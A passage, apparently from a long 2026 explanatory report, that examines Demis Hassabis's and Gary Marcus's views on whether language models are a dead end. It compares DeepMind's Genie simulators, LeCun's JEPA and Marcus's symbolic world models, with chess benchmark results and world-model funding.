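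Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, was less polite. Over breakfast the next morning, he told Heath that somebody has to pay for the computing power if people are to have access to it, and that he would happily discuss this any day with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world", meaning Google. Heath thought the irony was obvious, but he also called it "a nice bit of spin" to present the advertisements as a democratic virtue when OpenAI had a clear financial motive.

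Altman was reportedly in the Middle East that week, raising tens of billions of dollars, and he does not seem to have answered Hassabis himself. He does sometimes answer rivals. When Anthropic released commercials in early February mocking the idea of advertisements in chatbot conversations, he called them "clearly dishonest", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). He may have said nothing about the CNBC interview because he did not regard it as an attack, or because he had not heard it. Brockman's interview in April is the closest thing to a technical reply from OpenAI.

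### Google's interest in the comparison

Lehane had a point, since Google's main business is advertising and Hassabis was criticising a competitor for copying it. Hassabis told Axios that search is different because a person who searches has a clear intent, whereas an assistant is supposed to act on its user's behalf. The distinction is reasonable, but it also suits Google, which makes its money from search.

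Hassabis was also careful about whether Gemini would carry advertisements. He admitted that Google was still brainstorming about how to approach advertising. When Kantrowitz said he had read that Google was telling advertisers it planned to bring ads to Gemini in 2026, Hassabis answered, "We have no current plans. That's all I can say."

Google also gains when people compare the two companies' finances. According to Axios, Google was funding its AI build-out with a smaller share of debt than any other operator of the largest data centres, and its cash had let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research without worrying much about revenue. In their own commentary, as summarised by Stellar Moments, the CNBC hosts said that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuous fundraising and could fail if investment shrank, while Google, Microsoft and Meta could absorb the losses. Hassabis said that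 his job was to make sure Google would win whether or not there was a bubble.

The companies' commercial interests bear on the scientific question. If AGI needs both scaling and new kinds of research, a company that can pay for both has the advantage. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's deep research bench was an advantage for this reason, while Brockman said that OpenAI could not follow two branches of research at once. OpenAI therefore had good reason to tell people that the GPT series would be enough, since it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion and had just given up its video generator.

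The commercial rivalry helps explain why the press could so easily take a remark about the limits of language models as an attack on Altman, though neither man's view is wrong because it suits his employer. Heath left Davos with the impression that the industry had decided to "gang up on OpenAI", and some of OpenAI's rivals told him they were frustrated that an unprofitable company kept beating them to deals for computing capacity. Hassabis was also openly competitive. When Kantrowitz said he had started to feel bad for the opponents of DeepMind's technology, meaning the board game and video game champions its programs had beaten, Hassabis replied that he had thought Kantrowitz meant Google's AI competitors, and said, "Them I'm okay with."

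## Gary Marcus's claim that Hassabis now agrees

On 22 January 2026, a week after CNBC released the episode, Marcus announced on his Substack newsletter that Hassabis now agreed with him. He marked the post, *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest*, as "breaking" news and wrote in its headline that Hassabis was the latest person to call ChatGPT "a dead-end" and to want the field to focus on world models. In the roughly 60 words that followed, he named the Times of India as his source, pointed readers to an earlier essay of his on world models, and recommended a paper he had written in 2020. He did not cite the CNBC recording. He dropped the newspaper's "might" and its reference to superintelligence, and attributed the altered claim to Hassabis.

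"The latest" suggests that Marcus was keeping count of people who had come to agree with him. He had reason to, because several leaders of the field had mocked his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" (deep learning is the training of large neural networks). In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalled Altman's response: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." He then listed people who seemed to be changing their minds, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who he thought had echoed his themes. In the words Marcus quoted, though, Nadella only noted a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall and called some scepticism good. Marcus seems to have counted Hassabis as an ally just as loosely.

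### Marcus's case in 2020

The argument behind the post is much more careful than its headline. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) aimed for what he called robust AI, a more modest goal than AGI. A robust system could reliably apply what it knows in many kinds of situations, as an ordinary adult does, but would not necessarily be brilliant at anything.

Marcus started from a common view in cognitive science, that a person or animal takes in information, builds an internal model from it and uses the model to decide what to do. Video games work similarly. The program keeps a record of where each character is and what it is carrying, updates the record after every move, and uses it to work out what happens next. His central claim was that AI will never be robust unless it does something like this, which he thought would require four things.

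The first is a way to represent general rules. Marcus described a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, such as 0010 and 1010, and so end in 0. Given 1111, it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 during training. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input. A programmer could write the rule as f(x) = x, where x is a variable that can stand for any number, so it would work for numbers that nobody had tried before.

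Symbols and variables don't learn by themselves, however, so Marcus wanted to combine them with neural networks, which do. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. The copying example is persuasive evidence that a network can fit its training data and still miss the rule. But it uses a multilayer perceptron, an old, simple kind of network, and Marcus acknowledged that success depends heavily on how a researcher sets up the problem. For both reasons, the example can't show that a large language model must fail in the same way.

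His second requirement is a large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes. Most people know that if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, regardless of the bottle's size or contents. Marcus gave the start of such a sentence to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and one of its continuations was that the water "will probably roll". He called GPT-2 "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas".

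Marcus expected a machine to learn most of its knowledge, but to start with some built-in understanding of time, space and causality, so that it would not have to discover that objects still exist when hidden. He did not want programmers to type in everything it should know. The Cyc project had been trying that since 1984, and he thought its thousands of person-years of work had produced little.

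The third requirement is reasoning, which lets a system work out new facts instead of storing them all. Cyc could draw sophisticated conclusions about who believed what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only because its staff had translated the plot into formal logic by hand.

Finally, a robust system needs what Marcus calls cognitive models, and what most AI researchers would call world models. These keep track of particular people and things as they change. If someone puts two books on an empty shelf and then adds another, a listener now pictures three. GPT-2 had trouble with this. Marcus gave it a prompt in which someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and had not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were. Its output was "At my mom's house," which is a place, but the wrong one.

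Marcus doubted that more data would fix this. Google had just released Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, and in one conversation it named the same band as both its favourite and its least favourite. He wrote that waiting for cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". He also thought time spent improving word prediction might be better spent building such models.

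### Why he wants explicit representations

The earlier essay that Marcus linked in January was probably *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, a long 2025 piece that applied the same argument to the chatbots that followed GPT-2. In it, Marcus wrote that ordinary software stores facts where a programmer can find them. A database has an entry for each person, and changing the entry changes every answer that depends on it. Nobody can open a language model and point to where it stores all its information about one person, or to the procedure that updates that information.

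Marcus's example was the American actor Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT had described as British. The correct information was on the first page of Shearer's Wikipedia article, which was presumably in ChatGPT's training data. Marcus argues that such errors occur because a language model has no single record to look up, so it reconstructs the answer from scattered fragments each time, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. Connecting the model to a web search helps, but he considers that only a partial solution.

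Marcus made a similar argument about safety. A company can instruct a language model not to help anyone make biological weapons, but he thinks the language model cannot apply the instruction reliably unless it can connect it to a model of biology and of the conversation.

The argument's weak point is its inference that no record exists because nobody can find one. A network could represent a person, or a chessboard, in a form that its makers don't know how to read. Marcus had allowed for something like this in 2020, when he wrote that a designer might unknowingly build a network that manipulates symbols. He added that if such a network succeeded, it would be a victory for symbols as well as for neural networks. That may be fair, but it makes his position hard to refute, because he could claim that almost any successful network is a hidden hybrid.

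Marcus has also proposed a test that doesn't require examining an AI system's internals. In the "comprehension challenge" he described in Communications of the ACM, a system watches a new film and answers questions about why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. He said he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that could do this with films outside its training data.

### Chess

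Chess was Marcus's main example in the 2025 essay. It suits his argument because the rules are public and never change, the board is small, and language models have trained on huge numbers of games. Marcus argued that if they can't form a reliable model of a chessboard, they are unlikely to form one of anything messier.

He explained that a model can play the first few moves of a game by continuing a sequence that appears many times in its training data. After White moves the king's pawn and then a knight, the usual reply is common enough for the model to find from statistics alone. By the middle of the game, there are billions of possible positions, and almost none of them are in the training data. The model then has to track where the pieces are, and it begins to make illegal moves.

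When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained why. But it made that move in a game one of his readers sent him. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made a subtler error when it tried to capture a knight with a pawn that was shielding its own king from Black's queen. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France who ran the test, told Marcus he had forced o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves.

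Later that year, Acher, in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, did the same to OpenAI's next flagship with a simple four-move sequence, though he admitted the example was very specific. *LLM Chess* (2025) compared more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. But The Spectator reported that most games in an August 2025 tournament between general-purpose chatbots ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

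Models have since become much better. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes models released as late as November 2026, records how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal.

| Model | Legal first attempts | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 99.8% | 13 | 2243 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 61 | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 98.2% | 11 | 1867 |
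| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 99.6% | 118 | 1643 |
| o3 | 99.2% | 27 | 1334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.8% | 299 | −500 |

(The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. A program that moves at random has a rating of 400.)

The best of these models plays at roughly the level of a strong club player, although 13 games leave a wide margin of error. Marcus predicted that models would get lost by the middle of the game, but they usually no longer do. Of the two oldest models in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct almost always moves legally, although it came out in 2023 and does not reason before it answers, while its close relative GPT-3.5 Turbo fails about half the time. This is also a problem for Marcus, because it shows that illegal moves by one chatbot are poor evidence about what next-word prediction can learn.

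Marcus could still reply that a model that almost always makes legal moves is not reliable. If its errors were independent, a model that moved legally 99.5 per cent of the time would attempt an illegal move in about 18 per cent of games in which it made 40 moves. At a rate of 98.2 per cent, it would attempt one in about half of such games. Marcus's standard is an experienced human player, who would practically never try to jump a queen over a knight.

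The ranking also makes the task easier because its software gives the model a diagram of the current position, along with the list of moves so far, before each move. The model has to work out which moves are legal, but it does not have to keep track of the board by itself, which is the ability Marcus says is missing.

*ChessBench* (July 2026), a short report by Anthropic's model Claude on another chess benchmark, is more pessimistic and shows how much the set-up can matter. It gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of only 1149, while the Lichess ranking puts the same model at 2178 on its high setting, though the scales may not be comparable. In one test, giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent, which the report treats as confirmation that the model had lost track of the board. Even with the list, the model made an illegal move about a quarter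 of the time, so something else must have been going wrong too.

### Where Marcus and Hassabis agree

Marcus was right that he and Hassabis have a lot in common. Both doubt that scaling will be enough. "Scaling may be part of the solution," Marcus wrote in February 2025, "but we will likely need genuinely new ideas". This is consistent with what Hassabis said at Davos. Both also want AI systems to understand cause and effect better, and both think this requires a world model.

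Marcus and Hassabis also agree about hybrids. Hassabis mentioned hybrid systems, which he said people sometimes call neurosymbolic, when Kantrowitz asked him whether a system with a lot of hard-coded parts could count as AGI. His examples were AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo uses neural networks to judge positions and a conventional search procedure to explore possible moves. Marcus had cited AlphaGo as a successful hybrid in 2020 and pointed out that its neural networks play worse without the search.

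Still, Hassabis first answered the question "No", then added that it depended on what "a lot" meant. He regards learning as almost the definition of intelligence. Marcus had criticized the line of work that produced AlphaZero. He thought DeepMind was wrong to treat doing without human knowledge as a goal in itself, because what works in a game with fixed rules may fail in ordinary life. Both men want symbols and learning in one system, but Marcus would build in more from the start.

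### Where they disagree

Marcus and Hassabis disagree mainly about the role of large models, which Hassabis considers the key component of AGI. Hassabis rejected the "dead end" view in a Davos interview, and the audio came out the day before Marcus published his post. His disagreement with the headline was therefore already public, though Marcus could reasonably have missed it.

Marcus's own position is less settled than the headline suggests. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called language models useful. A dress rehearsal isn't part of the performance, so the image fits the view that AGI will come from something else. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, however, he argued at a 2026 software conference only that language models are not enough alone, and would not reach AGI without symbolic methods alongside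 neural networks. He also said that AI companies had quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for example in Claude Code.

If Marcus is right that Claude Code is a hybrid, a language model is already useful inside one, which is hard to reconcile with calling the technology a dead end. It remains unclear whether the neural part of a future hybrid will be a large language model or something that replaces it. In 2020 Marcus was unsure whether deep learning, as then practised, would keep its place, a doubt Hassabis does not share.

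Marcus and Hassabis also disagree about how much it helps to train a model on images and video as well as text, as Google does with Gemini. In a 2020 footnote, Marcus said he thought that adding images to GPT-2's training might improve it but would not give it the internal models it lacked. He noted that blind children develop rich models of the world without sight. In the 2025 essay, he used a clip from Google's video generator Veo 3 to argue that the system's connection to the real world was too weak.

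Another footnote in that essay makes the January headline harder to defend. In it, Marcus noted that a DeepMind paper on world models used the term in a different sense from his. He found the work interesting and partly in line with his own, but suspected that this kind of model would not be enough for AGI. He therefore knew months before the CNBC interview that someone from DeepMind who calls for world models may not mean the kind he has in mind.

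Marcus and Hassabis both think language models are not enough, but they judge them by different standards. Marcus thinks the models lack the everyday reliability of an ordinary adult, while Hassabis measures them against Einstein and Mozart. A model that never lost track of a chessboard or a bag of laundry would answer much of Marcus's complaint but still be far from AGI as Hassabis defines it.

### The comments

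Most commenters on Marcus's post accepted the headline's account of what Hassabis had said and argued about whether world models or neurosymbolic AI would work any better. One called world models "the next pitch to VCs". Another asked for the best current neurosymbolic research, since Marcus's paper was from 2020 and cited even older work. A few defended language models, including one who said they were a dead end only in the way a hammer is for someone who wants to drive in a screw.

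One reader questioned only the headline's novelty. "Calling this 'breaking' is a bit much," the reader wrote, because DeepMind had been "on Gary's side" since before OpenAI existed. Someone replied that Hassabis's remarks were "the clearest statement i have seen from Demis" that language models are "likely a dead end" and that world models are necessary. The same person added that Hassabis had been exploring world models for a while, although DeepMind had started with a model-free approach to Atari games.

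Marcus may have written that reply, since he had discussed the Atari program at length in 2020, but nothing confirms this. Whoever wrote it was more cautious than the headline, putting "likely" before "a dead end".

The point about Atari answers the first reader well. DeepMind's program learned which actions earned points without any explicit record of the ball or the paddle. It became superhuman at some games, but later experiments with Breakout found that similar systems did drastically worse when the paddle was moved up a few pixels. DeepMind also worked on hybrids such as AlphaGo, so its history supports both sides of the exchange.

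Another reader raised a more damaging objection, asking why so much of DeepMind had gone "full on" into Gemini if the company had agreed with Marcus all along. Someone answered that DeepMind has a responsibility to Google's business and must keep up with its competitors. That is surely part of the explanation, but the simpler one is that Hassabis thinks models like Gemini will be at the centre of AGI. He had told Kantrowitz so, which nobody in the thread mentioned.

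Marcus has not added a correction to the post, and he does not seem to have responded publicly to Hassabis's rejection of the phrase.

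## What each party means by a world model

Hassabis, LeCun and Marcus all want AI systems to have world models, but would build them differently. Google DeepMind trains simulators that generate video or scenes that a user can explore. LeCun wants a network that predicts how an abstract summary of a scene will change, without generating images of the scene. Marcus wants an explicit record of the things in a scene and their relations, which a program can query and a programmer can read.

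A glass falling off a table shows how these differ. Suppose the table is 75 centimetres high and someone pushes a glass of water over the edge. Ignoring air resistance, the glass reaches the floor after √(2h/g) seconds, or about 0.39 seconds, where h is the height in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Anyone watching would expect the glass to fall, probably break and leave a puddle, but nobody could predict where each piece would end up.

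### Veo and Genie

DeepMind uses "world model" to mean a system that simulates parts of the world so that an agent can predict the effects of its actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). An agent is a program that acts to achieve a goal.

Veo, Google's video generator, covers only part of that definition. It turns a written description of the falling glass into a finished clip, and the viewer can't intervene to catch the glass. Veo 3's clips were also limited to eight seconds, according to TechRadar's *Watch this*. Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics", but this is a developer's opinion of its own product, and LeCun would dispute it.

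Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, lets the user move through a generated place. The user describes the place in words, and the model generates a first frame. When the user presses a key to move, the model generates the next frame from the description, the frames so far and the key press. It generates 24 frames a second at a resolution of 720p.

This procedure is autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) pointed out that large language models write text in the same way. DeepMind's leading world model of January 2026 therefore had a good deal in common with language models, which world models were going to replace, according to the headlines.

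At 24 frames a second, the glass takes about nine frames to fall. Genie 3 generates each frame from the numbers its network learned in training and the frames it has already generated. It draws the glass a little lower each time because falling things look like that in video, and it stores no record of the glass, its weight or its height above the floor. If the fall took 12 frames, gravity would be about 40 per cent too weak. Many viewers wouldn't notice, but a robot that had learned to catch glasses in such a simulation might well miss a real one.

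The user may not be able to push the glass at all. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list a limited range of actions among Genie 3's weaknesses. Users and agents mostly move around, and other changes come from typed instructions, which DeepMind calls "promptable world events". Someone could type that the glass falls off the table, but then no agent has to work out how hard to push it.

Genie 3's visual memory reaches back up to one minute, or 1,440 frames. If a user leaves the kitchen and returns after 30 seconds, the broken glass should still be there. After two minutes, the model might show a clean floor, or the glass back on the table. Small errors also build up from frame to frame, which is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider generating a world frame by frame harder than producing a whole video at once.

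Google DeepMind describes the consistency Genie 3 does have as emergent, meaning that it arose from training rather than being programmed in. Other methods, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, keep a scene consistent by storing an explicit three-dimensional model of it. Genie 3 works without one, which is impressive, but it also means there is no stored scene to check when the generated images are wrong.

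Genie 3's other published limits are fairly severe. It supported only a few minutes of continuous interaction and struggled to simulate several independent characters affecting each other. It could not reproduce real places accurately, and it often rendered legible text only if the user's description included the words. DeepMind first gave access to a small group of academics and creators.

DeepMind wants these simulators partly to train other AI systems. It tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for three-dimensional virtual environments. DeepMind gave SIMA a goal, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which did not receive the goal. In TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025), Hassabis describes this as "one AI playing in the mind of another AI". He also says there that having a model generate a consistent world from scratch is one of the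 best ways to test how deep it is.

A training ground still falls short of what Hassabis asked for on CNBC, which was AI systems that run simulations internally to test an idea. Speed is one obstacle. The glass hits the floor in 0.39 seconds, but a simulator that runs in real time needs 39 seconds to try 100 ways of catching it one after another. Running many copies at once would be faster, but it takes a lot more computing power. This is presumably why Hassabis wanted world models efficient enough for practical planning.

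### Genie 4 and Gemini

DeepMind replaced Genie 3 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a model with sound, better physics, more natural human movement and "steering powered by Gemini models". The steering is the most relevant change here. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a Gemini model monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened.

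The research team calls this a "hybrid world model", according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). A language model works out what should happen, and a diffusion model draws it. In the report's example, a kitchen fire should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting, rather than random changes in the picture. For the glass, Gemini could plan for the water to spread and somebody to fetch a cloth.

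Genie 4 is a fairly direct example of the convergence of world models and language models that CNBC predicted in its description of the January interview. DeepMind used its language models to fix a weakness in its world model, whose generator had trouble keeping a long chain of causes and effects in order.

Genie 4 has not solved the memory problem. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, says that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. It gives the limit on continuous interaction as "around a minute". According to 虎嗅网, The Verge had reported two minutes at launch, twice the limit of the trial version of Genie 3. Both figures are shorter than the few minutes that Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave for Genie 3 in 2025, so image quality and control seem to have improved more than duration.

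Viewers found errors in Google's launch footage. In comments collected by Popular AI, they described a second castle that appears as the camera moves, a tower that changes from square to round, and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet, although Google's published prompt for that scene specified a rider without one. The viewers were watching selected clips, so their comments don't show how often such errors occur. The errors also don't show that Genie 4 lacks any internal representation of space, since a system can have one that is unreliable.

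On 18 November, Google opened Genie 4 to eligible AI Ultra subscribers (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The product page also describes an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a robot's task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation runs. The result is a video of a robot doing the task, which doesn't establish whether a real robot could learn the task from it.

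### LeCun's JEPA

LeCun thinks drawing the scene is a mistake. He set out his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. AMI Labs is now developing it, according to Data Phoenix. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to summarize its input. A JEPA computes one embedding for what it has been shown and another for what it has to predict, and learns to predict the second embedding from the first.

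Take a recording of the falling glass and cut it at the moment of the push. Call the part before the cut x and the part after it y. An encoder, E, turns x into an embedding. A second encoder, Ē, does the same with y. A third network, the predictor P, receives the embedding of x and, if there is one, a description of the action a, which here is the push. It then guesses the embedding of y. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error

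L = ‖P(E(x), a) − Ē(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the guess and the actual embedding. (Versions of the method differ in how they measure the distance, and many hide patches of the video instead of its ending.) A simple network that predicted pixels would minimise ‖G(x, a) − y‖² instead, where G(x, a) is its guess at the video itself.

The two formulas penalize different errors, though they look almost the same. The video y contains the position of every splinter and every reflection in the puddle, and a pixel predictor's loss rises with each one it gets wrong. The encoder Ē can leave these details out. If its embedding captures roughly that the glass is broken and the floor is wet, the predictor can get that right without predicting where any particular splinter went.

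Because the encoders can leave things out, both could give the same list of zeros for every video. The error would then be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One common remedy is to make Ē a slowly changing average of past versions of E, so that training does not directly adjust Ē to reduce the error. Another is to add a penalty if the embeddings of different videos are too similar.

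Abstraction doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. If the glass breaks half the time, the guess with the smallest average squared error lies midway between the embeddings for "broken" and "intact", and may describe neither. LeCun's design therefore allows an extra variable whose values stand for different possible outcomes. Diffusion video generators avoid this problem by drawing one possible outcome at random. That is enough for a convincing video, but a robot deciding whether to move the glass would also benefit from an estimate of how likely it is to break.

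A JEPA is meant for planning. To avoid breaking the glass, a robot would encode the current scene, use the predictor to test several possible movements, and choose the one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of a glass standing safely on the table. Because it would not have to generate frames, each test could take much less computation than in a simulator like Genie.

The encoder can, however, leave out something important. It might omit a hairline crack in the glass because the crack barely affects the training error, even though it could greatly affect what happens when the glass hits the floor. An engineer would have trouble finding the mistake because the prediction is a list of numbers, not a picture.

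Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun wants AMI to build systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. The training objective above addresses physics most directly. It does not require the system to remember an hour later that the glass is broken, so persistent memory would need another mechanism.

### Marcus's explicit record

Marcus would store the fact that the glass is broken as an explicit statement. His 2020 paper describes an internal model that lists the entities in the world, their properties and how they relate. A simple version for the glass might look like this.

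| Entry | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the glass | on the table | on the floor |
| Condition of the glass | intact | broken |
| Position of the water | in the glass | on the floor |
| Position of the table | in the kitchen | in the kitchen |

The system gets from one column to the other by applying general rules. An object without support falls. A fragile object that hits a hard floor breaks, and a broken container releases its liquid. The same rules work for a vase of flowers or a jar of oil because they refer to containers and liquids, not to this particular glass. Anything the rules don't affect, such as the table, stays as it was.

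This is an old idea. Marcus cites SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1971. It kept a record of the positions and properties of stacked blocks, updated the record as the blocks moved, and used it to draw conclusions.

Some of GPT-2's failures show what Marcus thought was missing. He gave it the start of a sentence about breaking a glass bottle that holds toy soldiers, and it continued that the soldiers "will probably follow you in there". When he told it that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it answered that there were now seventeen. A system that kept a record of the frogs would subtract two, add three and get seven. Both examples come from a very old model, so they illustrate the idea better than they describe language models in 2026.

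A record of this kind would prevent errors like the motorcyclist's helmet, since the helmet would be either on the list or not. But it can go wrong where Genie and JEPA do comparatively well. The system first has to turn a camera image into entries, and if it mistakes a plastic cup for a glass, the rules will predict that it will shatter. The rules also have exceptions, such as thick carpets and very sturdy glasses, and a programmer will not think of them all. Learning such rules from experience instead is one of the main problems that a neurosymbolic system still has to solve.

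### The objection that world models are a sales pitch

A reader commenting under Marcus's January post rejected all of this, writing that world models "as touted" are "just the next pitch to VCs [venture capitalists] with no substantive conceptual progress". Marcus himself recommends world models in the post, where he treats the limits of statistical models as an argument for "neurosymbolic AI and world (aka cognitive) models".

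The commenter also dismissed Marcus's own remedy, combining symbols with neural networks, as an attempt to "squeeze a right out of two wrongs". The line about venture capitalists comes from the same comment, so anyone who credits it to Marcus is crediting him with a comment that rejects his own research programme.

One of the reader's three reasons was that nobody knows how to model embodiment, the way that having a body shapes how people and animals understand the world, and that simulating bodies in video games is "a farce". Another reader under Marcus's post expanded on this idea, arguing that people start with what they can do in their surroundings rather than with neutral facts about them. They consider whether they can eat something, whether it might eat them, or whether they can jump across a gap. On this view, a person understands a glass on the edge of a table partly by having a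 hand that could catch it.

This is a reasonable criticism of Genie 3, in which an agent could do little more than move around. It applies less well to LeCun's approach, which includes actions in the prediction, though a numerical description of a push is still much less than having a body. A useful world model also may not need to be like a human one, since a machine could predict that the glass will break without knowing what it feels like to hold it.

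The reader's second reason was that symbolic AI had already failed at world modelling because symbols were unsuited to it. Somebody replied, "This simply isn't true." The reader then made a weaker claim, that whatever might be possible in principle, symbolic AI had in practice run into problems too hard to compute, which led to the first "AI winter", when funding dried up. The history is a fair warning to Marcus. But DeepMind's simulators and LeCun's JEPA learn from data and do not depend on hand-written symbols, so the failure of symbolic AI is little evidence against them.

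The reader's last reason was that they wanted more money to go to research and less to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Others in the thread complained that the label had become too vague. One wrote that "world models" means little more than "not just language in LLMs", and accused LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind World Labs, of pursuing "the dumbest approaches", such as generative video, 3D models and game engines. The complaint about the label is fair, given how different the three kinds of world model are, but the commenter is wrong about LeCun, since the main point of JEPA is to avoid generative video.

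### Who paid for world models in 2026

Investors liked the world-model label. On 10 March 2026, LeCun's AMI Labs, then less than three months old, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, so they received a little under a quarter of the company. In December, AMI had reportedly been seeking €500 million, or about $586 million.

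The venture capital firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital co-led the round with Jeff Bezos's investment office, Bezos Expeditions, as Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. They were betting on LeCun's reputation and ideas, because AMI had no product. LeCun had said the first year would go to research and products were years away, according to Futurum Group's *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*.

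AMI fits the first half of the reader's sentence well, since LeCun did pitch world models to venture capitalists and they invested. But AMI also planned to spend its first year on the research that the reader wanted somebody to fund. JEPA is several years older than the company, so LeCun did not invent the idea to attract these investors.

World Labs had a more mixed group of backers. Li founded the company in 2024. She is best known for helping to create ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that was important to the rise of deep learning. World Labs had raised about $230 million before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). On 18 February 2026, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors including the chip companies AMD and Nvidia, the design software company Autodesk, Emerson Collective,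 Fidelity and Sea. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* also lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Autodesk invested $200 million in World Labs and agreed to advise it, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). Autodesk makes tools for architects and engineers, so it has an obvious use for software that generates three-dimensional spaces. AMD and Nvidia have a different interest, since they sell the chips that world models run on and gain if AI companies find another use for those chips.

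On 28 September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*). Fei-Fei Li, a cofounder of World Labs, was to become AMD's chief scientist. The price was more than six times the total World Labs had raised, though AMD was paying in its own shares, and the deal was due to close by the end of the year (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*).

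The pitch had paid off for the investors within months, at least on paper. The price is weaker evidence that the technology works. AMD already owned part of World Labs through two funding rounds, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and it was also buying a famous scientist and her team to compete with Nvidia.

The reader's account does not fit Google DeepMind. Alphabet pays for its research, so Hassabis does not need to sell world models to venture capitalists. DeepMind had also introduced Genie 1 and Genie 2 by the end of 2024, before AMI existed. Hassabis does have a different commercial motive for promoting world models, because Google sells access to Genie 4 and competes with OpenAI.

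### What they had built by late 2026

The reader's other claim, that there had been no substantive conceptual progress, depends on what counts as conceptual. DeepMind's progress is the easiest to see. Genie 2, described in *Game Worlds on Tap*, was a diffusion model that generated game-like worlds and kept them consistent for up to a minute. Genie 3 did this in real time and for longer, and Genie 4 added sound and Gemini's planning. Although a sceptic could call most of this engineering, it was not obvious beforehand that a network predicting one frame after another would keep a building in place while the user looked away, without storing a model of it.

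World Labs has released Marble, which generates persistent three-dimensional worlds from text, images or video. It also has Atlas, a model that can generate and simulate 3D environments, according to gen-ai.news' *AMD Acquires World Labs for $8.2 Billion, Bringing Fei-Fei Li Onboard* (2026). A persistent world solves part of Genie's problem, because a table stays where it was when it is out of view. But predicting what will happen to a glass pushed off the table requires simulation as well as shape.

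AMI is harder to judge because it has set aside its first year for research, so a lack of products by late 2026 would not be evidence against it. JEPA is the clearest example of a new concept among the three companies, since it changes what the network has to predict. AMI has to show that this concept leads to robots or other machines that plan better than their competitors.

Another commenter set a more specific standard, writing that the "holy grail" would be to derive a world model from data without human labels, as animals do when they predict what will happen, compare the prediction with the outcome and adjust. The commenter knew of no system that could do this. Genie and JEPA both learn in broadly this way, but more from recordings of the world than from acting in it, and so far neither the drifting castles nor the robot videos show that the resulting models are reliable.

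The reader who complained about venture capitalists was right that embodiment remains unsolved, but wrong to treat every world model as the same empty label. Popular AI suggests tests that would be more informative than launch videos or funding rounds. One is to put an object behind a wall, walk away, and come back to check that it is still there. Another is to repeat the same collision under different conditions and publish the failures along with the successes. For the glass, that would mean pushing it off the table a few hundred times, onto wood, tile and carpet, and comparing the predictions with what real glasses do.

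## Whether language models lack world models

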